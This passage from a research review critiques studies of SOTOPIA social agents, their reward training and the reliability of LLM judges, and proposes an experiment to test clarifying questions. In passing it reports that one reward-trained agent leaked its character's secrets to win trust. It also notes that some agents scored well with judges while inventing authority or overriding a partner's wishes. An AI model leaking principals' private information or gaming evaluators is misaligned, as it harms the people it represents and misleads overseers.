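Xia and colleagues report "consistent improvements across all metrics", but they print only the Goal and Overall scores. Readers can't check the two scores the claim is about, to see whether Knowledge rose or Social Rules held steady. The paper also doesn't report how many questions each version asked.

The experiment also didn't include an agent that had the estimated goals but couldn't ask questions, so it can't separate the benefit of asking from the benefit of better guesses. Such an agent might have done just as well. If a buyer's estimated goals include getting the bicycle tonight, the seller can offer pickup tonight without asking.

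GPT-4o's help may also explain the gain. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B, with a Goal score of 8.19 when it plays the agent itself. When Wang and colleagues had Qwen do its own analysis, by thinking about the situation and choosing a strategy before each reply, its Goal score rose only from 6.71 to 6.74. This suggests that the earlier gain came from the quality of GPT-4o's analysis rather than from simply having an analysis in the prompt.

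GPT-4o also played the partner whose goals it was estimating. Messages that a model could have written itself may be unusually easy for it to interpret, so the estimates might be worse if the partner were a human or a different model.

The comparison with the unaided agent may also be unfair. Its Goal score on the hard scenarios is 5.90, but if the judge gives whole points, 14 conversations can average 5.86 or 5.93, not 5.90. The other two Goal scores on these scenarios, 5.93 and 6.14, are possible averages. The unaided score therefore probably came from a different set of conversations, perhaps in an earlier study, which would also explain why the same figures appear in Wang and colleagues' paper. If so, differences in settings or in the version of GPT-4o could account for some of the gain.

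Finally, the percentages in the text don't match the scores.

| Gain in Overall score | Stated | Calculated from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated goals over no help, all scenarios | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Estimated goals over no help, hard scenarios | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| Estimated goals over real goal, all scenarios | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Estimated goals over real goal, hard scenarios | 1.7% | 3.6% |

The stated gains are all smaller than the calculated ones, so the errors don't exaggerate the method's benefit, but some of the published numbers are wrong. The paper rightly calls its results preliminary. They are modest evidence that tracking a partner's goals helps a small model, but they show almost nothing about how questions affect knowledge or norms.

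### Rewarding an agent for gaining knowledge

Better evidence comes from Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, who report all seven scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in several steps:

1. The model learned to imitate conversations in which GPT-4o played both characters.
2. GPT-4o read finished conversations and rated how much each message contributed to a particular score, such as Knowledge.
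3. Another copy of Qwen learned to predict these ratings from the conversation up to that point.
4. The imitating model practiced writing replies, and the predicted ratings served as its reward.

The researchers produced agents with different priorities by changing which scores counted in steps 2 to 4. GPT-4o judged the agents' conversations with a partner that had completed only step 1. The table shows the results for all 90 scenarios, with two pairs of characters in each.

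| Reward | Knowledge | Social Rules | Secret | Relationship | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 4.56 | −0.06 | −0.09 | 3.08 | 7.80 |
| Knowledge | 6.42 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 3.00 | 7.76 |
| Relationship | 5.54 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 3.95 | 8.33 |
| Goal | 5.74 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 3.11 | 8.11 |
| All three | 6.00 | −0.08 | −0.61 | 3.81 | 8.57 |

Rewarding knowledge alone raised the Knowledge score by 1.86 points without lowering Social Rules. On the hard scenarios, Knowledge rose more, from 3.37 to 6.06, and Social Rules went from −0.06 to −0.01. An agent can therefore seek knowledge much more actively without the judge flagging more violations. This result comes closest to directly supporting Xia and colleagues' claim.

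The improvement in Social Rules is too small to mean much. Over 180 conversations, an average score of −0.06 is about 11 penalty points in total and −0.03 is about 5, so a single serious violation could reverse the difference.

The extra knowledge also did little to help the agent reach its own goals. Its Goal score stayed flat over the full set of scenarios and rose only from 6.76 to 6.93 on the hard ones. Rewarding a good relationship raised the Goal score much more, although it raised Knowledge only half as much. One explanation is that the agent learned things that didn't affect what it should do next.

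Rewarding all three scores together produced the best Goal score but also the worst Secret score, which fell from −0.09 to −0.61. That is roughly 90 more penalty points over the 180 conversations. The agent may have shared private information to win the partner's trust. Zhou and colleagues describe one such conversation, in which a prison inmate has to persuade another to confess. The model playing the persuader opens by revealing the character's secret, that she covered something up for her brother. This might encourage the other inmate to talk, but it gives away the secret even if the persuasion fails.

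However, the agent rewarded for knowledge alone kept its secrets slightly better than before, so seeking knowledge doesn't necessarily cause leaks. Changing the mixture of rewards gave inconsistent results. When Yu and colleagues doubled the weight on knowledge, Secret fell to −1.18 and Social Rules to −0.33 across all scenarios, while Knowledge barely changed. On the hard scenarios, the same change slightly improved Secret and Social Rules but lowered Knowledge. Some of these differences probably come from chance variation between training runs.

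### Why more knowledge doesn't mean more questions

The experiment shows what happens when an agent is rewarded for knowledge, but Yu and colleagues didn't count questions either. GPT-4o's instructions were to rate a message's contribution to Knowledge by whether it led to new, important and relevant information, with no mention of questions. An agent could earn this reward by asking questions or by bringing up a subject that gets the partner talking.

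It could even earn the reward by giving information. In one published conversation, an agent named Naomi tries to persuade a friend to share the only blanket on a cold camping trip. The researchers credit her with using knowledge when she says that she will "stay close to the flames", although she is only stating her own plans and learns nothing about her friend by doing so.

In another published conversation, the agent trained on all three rewards plays a man at a support group, and an art student with social anxiety asks him for advice. The agent recommends small steps, an art class and breathing exercises, but in three long replies it never asks which situations the student finds hardest. One conversation is weak evidence of how much agents ask after this kind of training, but the researchers present this one as an example of good guidance.

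The agent trained on all three rewards also talked far more. Its messages averaged 77 words, compared with 37 after imitation alone, and its conversations averaged 19.6 turns out of a maximum of 20, compared with 14.4. Longer conversations give both parties more chances to learn, whether or not anyone asks a question. This could be why rewarding the goal or the relationship also raised Knowledge by about a point. The researchers don't report conversation length for the agent rewarded only for knowledge.

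Long replies can be a side effect of this kind of training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* that their agent wrote longer and longer answers without improving its strategy, so they added a length penalty. A similar penalty would make it easier to tell whether an agent gains knowledge by asking good questions or just by talking longer.

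The results are also partly circular, because GPT-4o provided the ratings for training and then judged the trained agents. Yu and colleagues checked this with other judges but reported only the Goal and average scores, and their human raters scored only Goal. Rewarding all three scores instead of only Goal raised the Goal score on hard scenarios from 7.21 to 7.81 according to GPT-4o, but only from 5.80 to 5.89 according to people who read 28 conversations for each agent. If GPT-4o's Knowledge scores are inflated in the same way, the real gain in knowledge could be much smaller than 1.86 points.

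Yu and colleagues have released the agent trained on all three rewards, so other researchers could fairly easily run it in the same scenarios and count whether it asks more questions than a model trained only to imitate. A higher count wouldn't show that the questions caused the gain in knowledge, but if the agent asked no more than the imitation-only model, questions could hardly explain the gain.

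### How well the scores measure knowledge and manners

All of these results depend on a language model's judgment. Zhou and colleagues tested the original judge, GPT-4, by having people score about 200 of the conversations it had scored. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| Score | When models played the characters | When people played them |
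|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social Rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | 0.22 | not available |

At a correlation of 0.33, the human scores account for only about 11% of the variation in GPT-4's scores, so Knowledge is a poor measure for comparing individual conversations, though averages over many conversations may still be informative. When people played the characters, the correlation for Knowledge was so low that it could have been due to chance.

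People don't agree very well about Knowledge either. Two raters gave similar scores about 75% of the time, the lowest rate of any dimension. This is understandable, because raters have to judge whether the information is important to the character. One rater might consider a car's maintenance history very important to a buyer, while another might give it only a few points. Zhou and colleagues use this example to warn raters against giving a 10.

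Social Rules has a different problem because almost every agent scores close to the maximum of zero. GPT-4 gave the four models in the original study scores between −0.07 and −0.11. In the conversations that people checked for *Sentipolis* (2026), a study of simulated characters with emotions, violations were so rare that the usual statistics for agreement between raters became meaningless. *SocialGym* (2026) used SOTOPIA's scores for 4,588 rounds of social games, and the Social Rules score was almost always zero because deceiving an opponent in a game doesn't count as a violation. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), which follows the same characters through many conversations, found little change in any score except Goal and Believability, so it concentrated on those two.

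A score this close to its maximum can't show that an agent's manners have improved, and it can show that they have worsened only if the judge detects the change. Human raters were stricter than the judge, GPT-4. They gave characters played by GPT-4 an average of −0.36 for Social Rules, while the judge gave them −0.07. For characters played by GPT-3.5, the averages were −0.59 and −0.08. The human raters scored only a sample of the conversations, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but Zhou and colleagues also describe the judge as "overly optimistic" about both Social Rules and Secret.

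One reason may be that people received examples as well as the narrow written instructions. In one example, a character keeps negotiating after the other has offered a pizza and dessert, and the researchers approve of a small deduction for impoliteness. A model given only the instructions might not deduct anything.

Making the instructions more detailed didn't fix this. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 what each range of scores meant, the correlation between its scores and human ratings for Social Rules fell from 0.33 to −0.59, so it tended to give higher scores where people gave lower ones. The correlation for Knowledge stayed at 0.33.

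Even a perfect judge of Social Rules might miss the most important harm here, which is that the partner feels interrogated. If the bicycle seller asks four polite questions in a row about the buyer's plans, budget, schedule and family, no single question breaks a rule, but the buyer may still feel this way. SOTOPIA doesn't collect the partner's own report of that feeling. The Relationship score might reflect it, but a judge can only guess at it from the transcript, and an uncomfortable partner may stay polite.

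An agent can also score high on Social Rules by not pushing hard for its goals. When people and GPT-4 talked to each other in the hardest scenarios, the judge gave GPT-4 a perfect zero on Social Rules and the people −0.60. But the people achieved more of their goals, averaging 5.95 to GPT-4's 4.85. They bargained harder and stuck to their demands, while GPT-4 often proposed compromises. An agent that asks questions instead of bargaining might likewise score well on Social Rules without serving the person it represents very well.

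Newer model judges are probably better than the original GPT-4, but people still outperform them. *SocialArena* (2026) had language models and people compare 152 examples of social behavior and measured how often each group agreed with a panel of experts. Individual people agreed 84% of the time, and every model tested did substantially worse.

### Results from 2026

Recent studies have produced much stronger SOTOPIA agents, but most focus on whether the agent achieves its goal. Wang, Chong and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's Goal score to 8.78 by training it to plan a strategy before each reply, compared with the 7.32 that Xia and colleagues achieved with estimated goals and no training. Wang and Chong's main results include an Overall score but not Knowledge or Social Rules scores. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) also treats Goal as the main result and the average of the seven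 scores as a secondary one.

An average score can hide a serious trade-off. *SocialRL* (2026) tested trained agents against GPT-5.5 on the hard scenarios and reported Goal and Relationship separately. One agent, based on Qwen3-8B, scored higher on Goal than an agent trained only to imitate (5.94 vs. 5.11) but much lower on Relationship (0.26 vs. 2.30). An agent that learns to extract information from its partner could also harm the relationship in ways that its Goal score would not measure.

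Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* that even the Goal score can be misleading. Their test set, HICO-Bench, has 180 everyday situations in which two agents have to agree on a plan. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo to help with a presentation to a client. Only Maya knows whether she can attend. If she can, Leo should just review her slides, but if she can't, he should present in her place.

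After the conversation, each agent separately records the plan. A program checks that the two records match and that the plan meets both agents' private conditions. A language model then checks that the conversation supports the plan, for example that nobody invented the authority to approve something. An interaction succeeds only if it passes both checks. The table shows results for five of the thirteen models, each of which talked to Qwen3-8B.

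| Model | Goal score | Successful plans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 81% |

GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher Goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but far fewer of its plans succeeded. Across all thirteen models, 36% of the conversations with a Goal score of at least 8 failed one of the checks. For example, Leo might say, "Don't worry, I'll take over," which sounds helpful and may impress a judge, even though Maya wanted to give the presentation herself.

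This is a good setting for studying questions because Leo needs a fact that only Maya has. But Kang and colleagues chose not to reward questions, since Maya may mention whether she can attend before Leo asks, which would make the question unnecessary. When they trained Qwen3-8B to reach plans that worked, its success rate rose from 20% to 28%, but this doesn't show whether it asked more questions or made better use of what its partner volunteered.

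### A test that would isolate questioning

A decisive test could borrow the most useful feature of Kang and colleagues' design. They wrote two versions of each situation, which differ in one private fact and share no correct plan. In one version of the bicycle sale, the buyer would need the bicycle tonight and could pay the full price. In the other, the buyer could wait until Saturday but couldn't pay more than $80. The seller would see the same information in both. A seller who made the same deal in both versions would fail at least one, and a program could check the result without judging how pleasant the conversation sounded.

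The same model would write the seller's messages in every condition, and a separate model would estimate the buyer's goal. Neither should play the buyer or judge the conversation, so that no model interprets or scores its own messages. The conditions would differ only in what the seller does when its confidence is low.

| Condition | Does the seller see the estimated goals? | What the seller does when its confidence is low |
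|---|---|---|
| Ask | Yes | Asks a clarifying question |
| Guess | Yes | Acts on the most likely goal without asking |
| Chat | Yes | Makes a friendly remark that asks for nothing |
| Random timing | Yes | Asks as many questions as in "Ask", but on random turns |
| No estimate | No | Replies as it normally would |

The difference between "Ask" and "Guess" is the effect of questioning, a comparison missing from Xia and colleagues' experiment. "Chat" controls for the extra turn and the friendliness that come with a question. If "Random timing" does as well as "Ask", the confidence score isn't helping the agent decide when to ask. The difference between "Guess" and "No estimate" shows how much the estimated goals help by themselves.

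With simulated buyers, researchers could make the comparison more precise by copying a conversation at the point where the seller's confidence is low and continuing it under each condition, so that the seller has the same history every time. They should use several models as buyers, because the choice of partner can change the result. In Yu and colleagues' tests on hard scenarios, rewarding all three scores instead of only the goal raised the Goal score by 0.82 points when GPT-4o was the partner but by only 0.10 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was.

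To measure learning, the researchers could ask the seller privately after each turn how likely it considers each possible goal, and record the probability it gives to the real one. Unlike the Knowledge score, this measure would not count irrelevant facts, and it would penalize a seller that became confident of the wrong goal. The researchers should also record whether the buyer revealed the decisive fact in answer to a question or volunteered it. In half the situations, the buyer should have a reason to hide that fact.

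Testing whether the questions are rude would require people to play some of the buyers. Afterwards, they could say whether they felt interrogated, whether the seller pressed them for something private, and whether they would deal with the seller again. Outside readers could rate the same conversations, but their ratings should stay separate from the buyers'.

The results could support only one part of the claim. If "Ask" gave the seller a better idea of the buyer's goal than "Guess" but did not lead to more successful deals, it would have the same weakness as the agent that Yu and colleagues rewarded for knowledge alone. If it led to better deals but made more buyers feel interrogated, a developer would have to decide whether the better deals justified the buyers' discomfort.

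Showing that questions do no harm takes more conversations than showing that they help. A small study that finds no significant difference in manners may have missed one, so the researchers would have to decide in advance how much harm they could accept. Suppose 10% of buyers feel interrogated in the "Guess" condition, and the researchers would accept up to 15% in "Ask". If questions do no harm, the researchers would need about 450 conversations in each condition for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase. With only 14 conversations, as in Xia and colleagues' test on the hard scenarios, the true rate could be as high as 19% even if no buyer complained.
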